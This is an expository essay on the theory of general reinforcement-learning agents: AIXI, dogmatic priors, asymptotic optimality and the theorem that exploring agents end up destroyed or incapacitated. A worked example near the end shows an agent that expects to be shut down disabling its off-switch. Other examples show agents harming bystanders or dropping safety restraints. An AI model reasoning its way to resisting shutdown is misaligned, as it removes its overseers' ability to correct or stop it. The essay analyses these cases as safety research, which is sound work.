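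Let $V_\mu^*(h_{<t})$ be the best value still attainable in the true environment $\mu$ after the history $h_{<t}$ of the steps before $t$. The agent's own actions helped to produce that history. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class,

$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1 as $t$ grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero,

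$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left(V_\mu^*(h_{<k}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<k})\right) \to 0 ,$$

again with probability 1 and in every environment. The weak form tolerates infinitely many bad stretches if they take up a vanishing share of the agent's time.

Neither definition involves a prior, so this standard is objective, unlike Legg-Hutter intelligence. It also rules out some policies, which Pareto optimality does not. The dogmatic guesser fails both forms. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best attainable value is 1 at every step, while the value of the rule varies between 0.30 and 0.37, so the gap averages two thirds and never approaches zero.

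However, AIXI also fails with every other universal prior. Laurent Orseau proved this in 2010 and called the reason the "good enough effect", because at some point a Bayesian agent finds its current strategy good enough and stops looking for a better one. The proof uses an environment $\mu$ with a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2. The other action starts an excursion without any reward, after which the agent returns to where it began. Later excursions are longer. An excursion that starts at step $t$ lasts long enough that, at its start, all the reward the agent can still get is worth at most $1/t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an excursion lasts 44 steps if it starts at step 100 and 66 if it starts at step 1,000.

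Suppose that AIXI went on such excursions infinitely often. At the start of each one its true value is at most $1/t$, so by on-policy convergence the agent's own estimate of its value must also shrink to zero. But the true environment $\mu$ is deterministic, so its weight never drops below its prior weight $w_\mu$, and in $\mu$ the agent can get 1/2 by playing safe. The agent therefore always estimates that its best plan is worth at least $w_\mu/2$. This is a contradiction, so there must be a step $t_0$ after which AIXI never goes on an excursion again.

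In a modified environment, the neglected action leads to reward 1 at every step after $t_0$. AIXI has the same history as before, so it keeps taking the safe action and its value stays 1/2 below the best attainable value forever. A more sensible reference machine may postpone $t_0$ but cannot remove it.

Ordinary universal priors also fail the standard of asymptotic optimality. An agent with an ordinary universal prior fails in a world that improves after the agent has stopped checking, while an agent with a dogmatic prior can fail in a world as simple as an endless run of 1s. Asymptotic optimality does not distinguish between these failures, because it requires success in every environment.

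### Agents that explore enough

To meet this standard, an agent must never permanently stop exploring, since a better option may open up at any time. Each period of exploration must also be able to last as far into the future as the agent's discounting makes significant, because the reward may lie at the end of a long path. Three agents meet these requirements in different ways.

| Agent | When it explores | Gap to the best attainable value | Condition on discounting |
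|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | If the expected reward justifies it | May stay at 1/2 forever | |
| Thompson sampling | If it happens to draw an environment that suggests something new | Goes to zero in expectation | None |
| BayesExp | If it expects to learn more than a threshold amount | Goes to zero on average over time | Horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Inq | At random, more often if there is more to learn | Goes to zero with probability 1 | Horizon stays bounded |

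Thompson sampling draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. For the dogmatic guesser with 99% of its weight on hell, about one draw in a hundred produces an ordinary environment, which by then will almost certainly predict more 1s. The agent then guesses 1 on every step and collects a reward it could not have received in hell, which disproves the dogmatic belief. The chance that this hasn't happened after 500 draws is below 1%. AIXI has the same 1% of doubt but uses it only as a small weight in an average, where hell always outweighs it.

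Leike and co-authors proved in 2016 that the expected gap between Thompson sampling's value and the optimal value goes to zero in every environment of the class. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe this agent as weakly asymptotically optimal, but the 2016 result covers only the expected gap at late steps and left open whether the average over time also converges. Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because in some environments it makes a serious mistake infinitely often, although less and less frequently.

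Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) follows AIXI's policy most of the time. When the most informative plan is expected to yield more information than a set threshold, BayesExp switches to that plan, ignoring reward. It follows the plan for a full horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining rewards hardly count. The threshold falls over time, so smaller and smaller uncertainties trigger exploration. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for any choice of reference machine.

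In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, based on a theorem Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011. That theorem covers only deterministic policies. A deterministic agent that explores infinitely often is certain to be wasting reward at infinitely many steps, and one that stops exploring may miss a change. A policy that uses chance can avoid this dilemma. Cohen and colleagues give the example of exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. Such an agent explores about 7 times in the first thousand steps and 14 times in the first million. With probability 1 it never stops exploring, yet at any late step it is very unlikely to be exploring.

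Their own agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner or Inq, builds on this idea. It measures what it has learned by how far its weights have moved, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. An $m$-step expedition is the plan for the next $m$ steps from which Inq expects to learn the most. At every step Inq considers expeditions of every length, including those it could have begun earlier, and takes the next action of each with probability

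$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information it expects from the whole expedition and $\eta$ is a constant. With the remaining probability it does what AIXI would do. The first term in the braces keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Inq never commits itself to an expedition, so it completes one of $m$ steps only if it picks the right action $m$ times in a row. For a ten-step expedition the chance of doing so through these draws alone is at most about 1 in $10^{30}$.

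That tiny chance is still enough for the proof, because on-policy convergence covers everything a policy has a lasting chance of doing. If some expedition continued to offer information, Inq would continue to have a chance of completing it. But the prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn in total. The expected information from every expedition therefore goes to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Inq then predicts the results of any course of action almost correctly, including those it hardly ever takes, and can choose the best.

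Cohen and colleagues assume a bounded horizon, so that the agent doesn't become more and more far-sighted with age. Geometric discounting satisfies this assumption. The proof otherwise requires only that the true environment has positive weight and that the prior has finite entropy. Moving most of each environment's weight to a punishing twin preserves both properties. Inq would therefore eventually break out of a dogmatic prior, whether or not the hell was real.

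### Optimal in hell

Leike and Hutter doubted that asymptotic optimality was a good standard, even though it was the only one they listed that was neither trivial nor dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine. An agent can meet it by walking into a trap. The definition compares the agent's value with the best value still attainable, and in hell, where every reward is 0, both values are 0, so the difference stays 0.

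This standard can produce a strange ranking, in which an agent left with nothing does better than one that gets two thirds of the maximum. In the two-armed bandit, an agent that tries blue and jams the machine acts optimally from then on, because no action would do any better. Another agent, facing a harmless machine, stays on red, which pays 0.6 where blue would have paid 0.9. It fails because it never closes that gap.

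Their other objection was to the amount of exploration. BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to lose a great deal of reward or be dangerous. Exploration can be a poor choice even where nothing is dangerous. Suppose a machine has 101 arms. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others always gives 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms on average before it finds the best one, which loses roughly 50 units of reward to gain 0.01 per step, so it needs about 5,000 steps to make up the loss. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives almost no weight to rewards that far off, and AIXI with equal weights on the 100 possibilities would stay on the first arm.

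The mismatch is not limited to that example, because asymptotic optimality ignores any finite number of steps. An agent may waste its first million steps and still be asymptotically optimal. A discounting agent gives almost no weight to the distant future, so it is hard to see why it should accept a standard that depends entirely on that period. Leike and Hutter end their paper by leaving open what a good standard for general agents would be.

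Recent work has not settled on a standard either. Meulemans and colleagues treat dogmatic beliefs as a problem, which can be worse for the agents in their theory because those agents treat their own actions as evidence about the world. Meulemans and colleagues propose active exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to relieve the problem, but call doing this safely an open challenge, so the doubt about traps applies to their remedy too.

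*responses to all criticisms of aixi*, a post on the forum LessWrong by an AIXI researcher, rejects the complaint. It argues that the choice of reference machine encodes some knowledge of the world, and that an agent's refusal to run an experiment it judges too risky is "a reasonable feature not a bug". The post adds that people can correct the agent's misconceptions by giving it a suitable record of interactions, so it doesn't have to discover for itself what its actions do. A record with one rewarded departure would be enough for the dogmatic guesser, but someone else would have to make that departure first, and in a world with real traps they would be taking the risk that the agent refused.

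## The argument that an agent can be right to stop exploring

Leike and Hutter pointed out in 2015, as an objection to asymptotic optimality, that an agent can meet this standard while caught in a trap. In 2020 Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter, who had built the exploring agent Inq a year earlier, proved a stronger claim. Under one assumption about the true environment, an agent that meets the standard ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", which roughly means that it can no longer cause its own destruction even if it tries.

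AIXI does not meet the standard. Depending on its prior and what it has seen, it may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. The 2015 paper, which Hutter co-wrote, treated this as a source of "serious malfunctions". The later paper reported the same behavior but added, "Given our result, this seems like reasonable behavior." Cohen went further in his LessWrong post announcing the result, *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*. He described his attitude as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it", and said he would have a person or some trusted entity explore on the agent's behalf.

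### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

Suppose an agent has pressed a blue button ten times without any benefit and never presses it again. A second environment could match the true one until the eleventh press of blue and give reward 1 forever after that. If a program can describe the true environment, a slightly longer program can describe the second, since it only has to count presses as well. The second environment therefore belongs to the class, and an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well there too. But this agent never makes the eleventh press, so it has the same experience in both environments and never gets the permanent reward in the second, which means it is not asymptotically optimal.

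This counts as a failure only if the agent's value stays clearly below 1. An agent that already received perfect reward would gain nothing from the eleventh press. Cohen, Catt and Hutter therefore made the No Heaven assumption. For an agent with policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$, it gives, with probability 1,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V_\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t}) < 1 .$$

In the long run, the agent's value stays below 1 by some margin, which may be tiny. In the second environment, where a value of 1 is attainable, that margin never disappears, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. To avoid the contradiction, the agent has to press blue an eleventh time, then a twelfth, and so on without end.

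The argument also applies to an agent that acts partly at random, as Inq does. Such an agent could press blue at any moment, but in histories where it never does, the chance that it ever will shrinks to zero, and its value in the second environment falls to its value in the true one.

The argument extends to longer plans one step at a time. If the agent carries out the first two steps of a three-step plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one action short of finishing, and some environment in the class offers heaven for that action. The general result is the Try Everything lemma. If a situation keeps coming up and a program can recognise it from the history, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out every computable plan of finite length from that situation infinitely often.

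The environment in this proof, like the one behind the dogmatic prior, copies a familiar world until the agent takes a particular action. Here that action leads to heaven instead of hell. The hell environment affects AIXI only in proportion to its weight, which is why the dogmatic prior has to make that weight so large. An asymptotically optimal agent, by contrast, must succeed in every environment in the class, so the heaven environment constrains it however small its weight.

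### Destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem about destruction takes one more step. Call an event accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps coming up from which a computable plan of fixed length brings the event about with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent carries out this plan again and again. The probability that the event has still not happened after $N$ separate attempts is at most

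$$(1-\varepsilon)^N .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the chance that the event has not happened is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. It follows that, for any event, the probability is 1 that it either happens or stops being accessible (Theorem 1).

The event could be the agent's destruction. Cohen, Catt and Hutter deliberately left "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, that later observations and rewards no longer depend on what the agent does, or that a particular human, shown the record of the agent's life, would very probably agree that something had destroyed it. The theorem holds under each definition because it holds for every event.

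One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, and keep jumping for as long as it could.

Researchers already knew that agents fall into traps if they are built to earn nearly as much reward as the best policy from the start. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, but the theorem shows that agents that meet it also fall into traps in a dangerous world.

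For weakly asymptotically optimal agents the conclusion is a little weaker, because they can ignore opportunities that take up a vanishing share of their time. Suppose a door to heaven opens only at steps whose number is a perfect square. It opens infinitely often, but on only 0.1% of the first million steps and 0.0001% of the first trillion. A strongly optimal agent has to keep trying the door, while a weakly optimal one may leave it alone. Theorem 2 therefore concerns events that are regularly accessible, meaning accessible on a share of steps that does not fall towards zero. With probability 1, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. A weakly optimal agent might survive dangers that it meets more and more rarely, but it will not survive a cliff that it passes on one step in a thousand.

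### A Bayesian agent that gives up

To illustrate how a Bayesian agent comes to stop, Cohen, Catt and Hutter worked out a small example. The agent has two actions. Action 0 always gives reward 1/2. Action 1 gives nothing before some unknown step $i$ and reward 1 from then on, or else it never gives anything. The agent puts weight 1/2 on "never" and weight

$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

on each possible starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, which comes to 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1 and 1/24 for step 2. The discount factor is 0.9.

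If the agent always takes action 0, its value is 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries action 1 at step 0, keeps to it if it pays, and otherwise goes back to action 0 for good. With probability 1/4 the trial succeeds and the value is 1. With probability 3/4 the agent loses one step's reward, which leaves $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The total is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875 ,$$

so the agent should explore at some point early in its life.

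Now suppose that it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later ones had a total prior weight of only 1/204, against 1/2 for "never". After rescaling, "never" has weight 102/103, or about 99%. Another trial at any later step is then worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455 ,$$

even if every remaining possibility would have paid at once. That is less than the 0.5 the agent gets from action 0, so it never tries action 1 again.

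The same calculation works for a failure at any step $t$, which leaves weight $\frac{t+2}{t+3}$ on "never".

| Step of the last failed trial | Weight on "never pays" | Most that another trial can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 0.633 |
| 3 | 83.3% | 0.542 |
| 7 | 90.0% | 0.505 |
| 8 | 90.9% | just under 0.5 |
| 20 | 95.7% | 0.474 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.455 |

After a failure at step 7 or earlier, the agent will eventually try again, because once it has waited long enough, most of the remaining starting steps have passed. A failure at step 8 or later ends its exploration for good. It therefore makes at most nine failed trials in its lifetime.

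Stopping can lose the agent a lot of reward. If action 1 starts giving reward at step 500, the agent will very likely have stopped trying it by then, and will get half the reward it could from then on. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal in that world. Yet it is hard to say what the agent should have done differently when it stopped, given the low probability it then assigned to success and the reward it would have given up by trying again.

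### From the theorem to a defence of caution

The defence of an agent that stops exploring can be laid out in four steps:

1. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything.
2. In a dangerous world, an agent that keeps trying everything gets itself destroyed.
3. A standard that gets agents destroyed is not one they ought to meet.
4. So an agent that refuses to explore in a dangerous world is not defective.

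The claim that the agent must try everything assumes there is no heaven, but some simple worlds contain one. In the guessing game where every bit is a 1, an agent that always guesses 1 gets perfect reward, so the assumption fails for any agent that learns the game. The theorem therefore does not apply to this world, which is where the dogmatic guesser looked most foolish. An agent that could seize control of its own reward signal might also be able to reach a heaven. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) mention the argument that sufficiently capable reward maximisers can be expected to seize this control.

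The assumption weakens the argument less than it seems to. A supervisor can make it true by never giving a reward above 0.99, as long as the agent's class still contains worlds that give a reward of 1. And the three exploring agents, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, try everything whether or not a heaven is accessible.

A commenter on *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal* also objected to this claim, arguing that the result concerns an agent that has to do well in any possible universe, including ones where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter said he knows they won't change, so he can get good results without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that he is only "pretty sure" they won't, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. The proof does need those strange universes,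 and an agent whose class of possible universes left them out could be asymptotically optimal with less exploration. But leaving them out means giving them a weight of exactly zero, which a universal prior does not allow. An agent that gives them a tiny positive weight and declines to test them follows the commenter's recommendation but gives up asymptotic optimality.

### What "incapacitated" covers

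The theorem allows two outcomes, and the second could be harmless. Rohin Shah, who summarised the result for the Alignment Newsletter, took the second to mean that it becomes physically impossible for anything, including the agent itself, to destroy the agent. He thought this unlikely and concluded that one should expect the agent to be destroyed.

The technical condition is wider than his reading. An event stops being accessible as soon as no plan brings it about with a fixed minimum probability, and this can happen while the danger never quite disappears. Suppose the agent's first trial of a dangerous plan is fatal with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with 1/16, and so on, because it builds better protection each time. The probability that it survives every trial is

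$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac19\right)\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)\cdots = \tfrac12 .$$

Half of such agents try the plan forever and survive. The theorem still classifies them as "incapacitated", because the risk eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon$. They are then in the same category as an agent locked in a bare cell, even though they have lost only a way to destroy themselves.

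Cohen, Catt and Hutter conceded that an event could become inaccessible for esoteric reasons that have little to do with real incapacity. They also noted that an agent might arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine before the original stops receiving rewards, which would not count as destruction under some theories of personal identity. So the theorem alone does not establish that exploration is fatal. We must also assume that the world contains some dangers that stay roughly as dangerous however often the agent survives them. This assumption seems safe for a robot near a cliff, but it is less obvious for an agent that can rebuild its surroundings.

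### A limit and a finite life

Even if an agent that keeps exploring is eventually destroyed with probability 1, its destruction may take a very long time. Suppose an agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and each exploratory step has a 1% chance of being fatal. Its risk of destruction is about 13% over the first million steps and does not reach one half until after more than $10^{29}$ steps. An engineer whose machine will run for ten years could reasonably ignore what happens in the limit.

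Other exploring agents come to harm much sooner. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested small-scale versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a $10\times10$ grid in which each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The agents' priors allowed for this danger, giving equal weight to a tile being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, but the agents still explored until they fell into traps. How soon exploration harms an agent depends on how often it explores and how common traps are, and the theorem covers neither.

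The lack of a date for the agent's ruin matters less if the argument is against asymptotic optimality as a standard. Asymptotic optimality describes how an agent performs in the limit, so it is fair to judge the standard by what happens there, and asymptotically optimal agents tend to be ruined. This undermines the complaint that AIXI is defective because it is not asymptotically optimal, but it does not show that any particular exploring agent would be worse off than AIXI over its first thousand steps.

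### Excusing some refusals

If we accept all this and reject the standard, then a good agent leaves some things untried. But just as the danger of eating everything in a forest is no reason to starve, the danger of trying everything doesn't make every refusal to explore a good one.

Shah takes a middle position, that an agent with a good model of the world can explore areas where the model is uncertain but the agent is confident that nothing permanent will go wrong. He tries unfamiliar food in this way, unsure whether he will like it but quite sure that it won't kill him. The theorem allows such selective exploration, but it makes Thompson sampling, the remedy that Meulemans and colleagues suggest, look risky in a world with traps.

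Wei Dai, another commenter on *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, made the most direct challenge. He asked why, if AIXI's behaviour is reasonable, we shouldn't conclude that agents should be Bayes-optimal (optimal under their own prior) rather than asymptotically optimal. Cohen answered that little can be said about how much a Bayesian agent will explore, because "it all depends on its prior", and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. He thought a Bayes-optimal agent would balance learning and safety less badly than an asymptotically optimal one, but saw no guarantee that it would balance them correctly.

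That answer heavily qualifies the remark about reasonable behaviour, and by 2026 the qualification had become explicit. Ebtekar and Cohen repeat that an agent has to try every finite sequence of actions to be sure of learning an optimal policy. But they add in a footnote that AIXI may stop exploring "prematurely", and that its prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them, citing the 2015 paper on bad priors.

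### Stopping after a trial and never starting

The agent in the two-action example gives little support to the dogmatic prior. After its failure at step 100, it assigns 99.03% to the hypothesis that action 1 never yields reward. The dogmatic guesser with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ assigns 99.01% to hell before it has done anything. Both refuse to experiment, but the first agent started at 50% and became confident by trying the action and getting no reward.

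They also differ in how much they expect to lose from a trial. The example has no hell, so a failed trial loses only one step's reward of 1/2. The agent stops because even this small loss outweighs a chance of success below 1%. It would explore more with a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.9, because one lost step would matter much less. After the failure at step 100, another trial would eventually become worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.504 against 0.5 for not trying. The first failure that stops the agent for good comes at step 8 or later with a discount factor of 0.9, at step 98 or later with 0.99, and at step 998 or later with 0.999.

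Patience does not make the dogmatic agent more willing to risk hell, because hell has value 0 under every discount factor. The guesser broke its rule only when it cared about nothing beyond the next reward.

So the example supports an agent that explores while the trials are promising and do it little harm, and then gives up. It doesn't support an agent that refuses to explore from the outset because it is nearly sure, without evidence, that it will be punished. The theorem doesn't support that refusal either, because it counts against trying everything forever, not against pressing each harmless button once.

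The contrast is not entirely clean, because the agent in the example also owes its sensible behavior to a prior: someone chose to give "never pays" an initial weight of 50%. If that weight is raised above 10/11, or about 91%, and the rest of the example stays the same, including the relative weights on the starting steps, a first trial is not worth making at any step, so the agent never tries action 1. This agent does not fear hell, and it has no more evidence about the action than the dogmatic guesser has about breaking its rule.

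## When the fear protects and when it gives way

A dogmatic prior can keep an agent out of danger even though no evidence supports the prior. Someone who wanted a cautious machine might therefore choose a safe policy $\pi$ and make the agent nearly certain that any departure from it leads to hell. Leike and Hutter did not examine this use of their theorem, but we can derive from their formulas how such an agent would behave in simple, invented worlds. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent gives hell 99% of the weight for as long as it follows $\pi$, and no departure is worth more than 0.0099. The discount factor is 0.9 unless stated otherwise.

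### Two routes over a mountain

A delivery robot can take a road or a ledge, and it can switch between them at any step. The road is safe and gives reward 0.58 per step. The ledge gives 0.6, but at each step the robot has a 1% chance of falling, and from then on it gets reward 0. The value $V$ of staying on the ledge satisfies

$$V = 0.99\,(0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9\,V), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V \approx 0.545 .$$

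The road is therefore the better choice. A robot with an ordinary prior may still choose the ledge, because nothing it sees there reveals the danger until it falls. If it estimates the risk at 0.1% per step, it values the ledge at 0.594 and chooses it. It then has an even chance of falling within 69 steps.

With a dogmatic prior for the policy "keep to the road", the robot makes the same mistake about the risk, but the ledge's value of 0.594 counts only in the 1% of the mixture that contains no hell. Taking the ledge is therefore worth about 0.006, and the robot stays on the road. Its designer did not have to know about the ledge, because the prior protects against every danger off the road, foreseen or not, as long as the road itself is safe and keeps giving reward.

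If the designer chooses "keep to the ledge" instead, the same construction works against the robot. Suppose the robot correctly estimates the risk of falling at 1% per step. It would take the road with an ordinary prior, but with the dogmatic prior it values the road at 0.006 and the ledge at 0.545, so it stays on the ledge, where it has a 63% chance of falling within 100 steps. More accurate information about the danger hardly helps, because the robot would prefer the road only if the risk exceeded about 91% per step.

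| Prior | Estimated risk per step | Value of the road | Value of the ledge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% (too low) | 0.58 | 0.594 | Ledge |
| Dogmatic for the road | 0.1% (too low) | 0.58 | 0.006 | Road |
| Ordinary | 1% (correct) | 0.58 | 0.545 | Road |
| Dogmatic for the ledge | 1% (correct) | 0.006 | 0.545 | Ledge |

All the safety in this arrangement comes from $\pi$. The prior only discourages the agent from deviating from $\pi$, and it does so just as strongly when $\pi$ is deadly as when it is harmless. The theorem does not show that $\pi$ is safe, so the designer needs some other reason to think it is.

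### A pilot who leaves the controls alone

"Do nothing" may look like a policy that is safe everywhere. But suppose an agent takes over an aircraft in a slow descent, with a dogmatic prior for leaving the controls alone. It gets reward 1 for every step in the air and reward 0 after a crash. Its instruments show that the aircraft will hit the ground after $n$ more steps if nobody acts, so doing nothing is worth

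$$1 - 0.9^n .$$

Suppose also that pulling up works only if the agent starts at least five steps before impact. At that point doing nothing is still worth $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 0.41. Pulling up is worth at most 0.0099, even if it is certain to save the aircraft in any world without hell. The agent correctly predicts the crash but leaves the controls alone, because it is nearly certain that touching them would end its rewards five steps sooner.

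A more patient agent would survive. With a discount factor of 0.999, the five rewards before the crash are worth only about 0.005, while pulling up is worth almost 0.0099. This agent does nothing until the last step at which pulling up still works, then pulls up. Patience helps the pilot because its rule has only five rewards left to earn. It did not help the dogmatic guesser, whose rule would have gone on earning rewards forever. Even the patient pilot crashes if its last chance to pull up comes ten or more steps before impact.

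### An agent with little left to lose

The patient pilot breaks its rule because the expected value of $\pi$ has fallen below $\varepsilon$, where the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent follows $\pi$. In the maze that Aslanides simulated, the penalty was 5 per step for a trap and 1 for waiting. If the penalty for waiting had been 6, the agent would have walked straight onto tiles that it believed to be traps.

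The escape clause is less desirable if the agent expects its operator to switch it off. Leike and Hutter's definitions allow the stream of observations and rewards to end, which one can read as the agent's death, though they note that their results don't depend on this reading. Their formula for value counts no reward after the end, so being off is worth 0, the same as hell.

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the operator will switch it off before the next reward. If that does not happen, it expects to go on earning 0.5 per step. Following $\pi$ is then worth

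$$0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005 ,$$

which is below $\varepsilon$. Suppose that under the original mixture $\xi$, disabling the switch is worth 0.8. Under the dogmatic mixture it is worth $0.0099 \times 0.8$, or about 0.0079. That is more than 0.005, so the agent disables the switch. It has not changed its mind about hell, which still has 99% of the weight, but hell is no worse than what it expects from obedience.

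The agent doesn't always depart from $\pi$ when the value is below $\varepsilon$. In this example, it departs only if disabling the switch is worth more than 0.505 under $\xi$.

The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the surer the agent must be of the shutdown before it disables the switch. It must be more than 98.4% sure with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and more than 99.84% sure with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The designer cannot set $\varepsilon$ to zero, because every ordinary environment would then have zero weight and the prior would no longer be universal. Lowering $\varepsilon$ also makes it harder for the agent to abandon a bad $\pi$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the patient pilot never pulls up, because it values even a single remaining reward slightly more than the attempt.

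The operator could instead reward the agent for the step in which the shutdown happens. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at that step is worth 0.1, far more than the 0.0079 from disabling the switch. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same reward is worth only 0.001, which brings the value of obedience to about 0.006. That is still too little.

A fault in the reward signal can have the same effect as the threat of a shutdown. Suppose that $\xi$ is very simple, and the agent starts out treating every possible rate of reward under $\pi$, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After $n$ steps without any reward it expects to earn

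$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

per step. The theorem stops applying after 98 such steps, when this figure reaches 0.01. If one of the steps does bring a reward, perhaps through a glitch, the limit moves to 198 steps. So if someone forgets to connect the reward signal of a new machine, the guarantee that it will follow $\pi$ lasts for about a hundred steps. What it does afterwards depends on what $\xi$ predicts for the alternatives.

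### One departure is enough

The agent can also depart from $\pi$ without choosing to, through a motor fault or because an operator briefly takes over. If a positive reward follows, it cuts the weight of hell from 99% to 0, as with the dogmatic guesser, and no later experience can raise it again.

After a departure, $\nu$ predicts observation 0 as well as reward 0, so any other camera image also refutes it, even if the reward is 0. Spreading the weight over many punishing environments, as Leike did when he gave every environment a punishing twin, does not prevent refutation. All the twins predict reward 0 after a departure, so a single positive reward refutes all of them.

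The fear actually stops affecting the agent's choices before any such evidence arrives. In hell every action is worth 0. Once a departure has taken place, the value of a next action $a$ is therefore

$$V_{\xi'}^{*}(ha) = w(\xi \mid h)\,V_\xi^{*}(ha),$$

where $w(\xi \mid h)$ is the weight that the original mixture has left. This weight is the same for every action, so the best action under the dogmatic mixture is simply the best action under the original one. An agent may be almost certain that it is already in hell and still act exactly as it would with an ordinary prior. In particular, it has no special reason to go back to $\pi$.

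The robot on the road could lose its fear because of a faulty wheel. Suppose the wheel carries it onto a harmless meadow for one step, and it gets its usual reward there. Its fears of the meadow and the ledge came from the same hypothesis, so it loses both, even though the meadow provides no information about the ledge. The robot goes back to its own estimate of the risk, which is too low, and takes the ledge. If such a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of happening at each step, the chance of at least one in the first million steps is about 63%.

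The one exception arises when a fault occurs somewhere between the agent's command and the wheels. The history then shows the action that $\pi$ prescribes, followed by a surprising observation. Because $\nu$ depends on the actions in the history, and these show no departure from $\pi$, it goes on copying $\xi$ and the fear survives. The fear would also survive if an operator secretly changed the robot's movements without changing its record of its own actions.

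### Looking only one step ahead

The dogmatic guesser gave up its rule when it cared only about the next reward. Leike and Hutter call such an agent "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it".

On the mountain, however, such an agent would keep to the road. The punishment in $\nu$ begins with the step that departs from $\pi$, so even an agent with a horizon of one step, which ignores all later punishment, compares 0.58 for the road with about 0.006 for the ledge. It will therefore depart only where the next reward from $\pi$ is close to zero.

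If $\nu$ gave the normal reward for the departing step and started the punishment one step later, this agent would have nothing to fear and would take the ledge at once, for an expected reward of at least 0.594 instead of 0.58. A robot with a discount factor of 0.9 would still stay on the road, because leaving would bring it one ordinary reward, worth about 0.06, and almost nothing after that.

### An operator who takes over the controls

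In a LessWrong discussion of the 2015 result, one reader proposed forced departures as a cure. The agent would begin with a pure learning phase, in which an operator overrides its controls and makes it take many different actions, so that it unlearns its belief in hell. The reader expected all universal priors to lead to the same result after a long enough phase, though an absurd prior might need an extremely long one.

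For the prior in the theorem, the phase could be very short, because one override followed by a reward is enough to end the fear. But that same event sent the robot onto the ledge. An operator who steers the robot across the meadow to cure its fear of harmless ground also removes the only thing that kept it off a fatal route. To make the robot cautious about the ledge again, the operator would have to provide evidence about the ledge itself, most directly by letting it fall.

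Another participant asked how the operator would know when the agent had explored enough. A prior might give a large weight to a world that looks like ours, except that wonderful things happen if somebody blows up the sun. No training that an operator would allow could provide evidence against this hypothesis. The participant concluded that an agent with a good prior explores sensibly without being forced, and that forced exploration may miss errors in a bad prior. The proposer replied that even if someone wrote down the formula for a good prior, a real machine could at first only approximate it, so it would still need a learning phase.

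This objection applies to hell as well. We can alter $\nu$ so that it copies $\xi$ for the first 10,000 steps whatever the agent does, and punishes departures from $\pi$ only after that. Overrides during those steps give no evidence against this environment, and a universal prior can give it 99% of the weight. An operator who ended the learning phase at step 10,000 would see an agent that had tried everything and come to no harm. On the next step the agent would start following $\pi$, if it still expected more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. A learning phase removes the simplest dogmatic fear at once, along with any protection it gave, but it can leave a delayed one in place.

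### Harm that costs the agent nothing

In hell every reward is 0, so the agent fears only for its own reward. Suppose the mountain road passes a village and the robot leaks fuel into the village well. Its reward depends only on deliveries, so keeping to the road is still worth 0.58. The prior gives the robot no reason to stop, and because stopping to repair the leak would depart from $\pi$, the robot fears it as much as it fears the ledge.

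The prior protects people who are off the road, but only by accident. The robot will not drive through a playground to save time, because that would mean leaving the road. After being forced off the road just once, it loses this restraint and will drive through the playground if it expects more reward that way.

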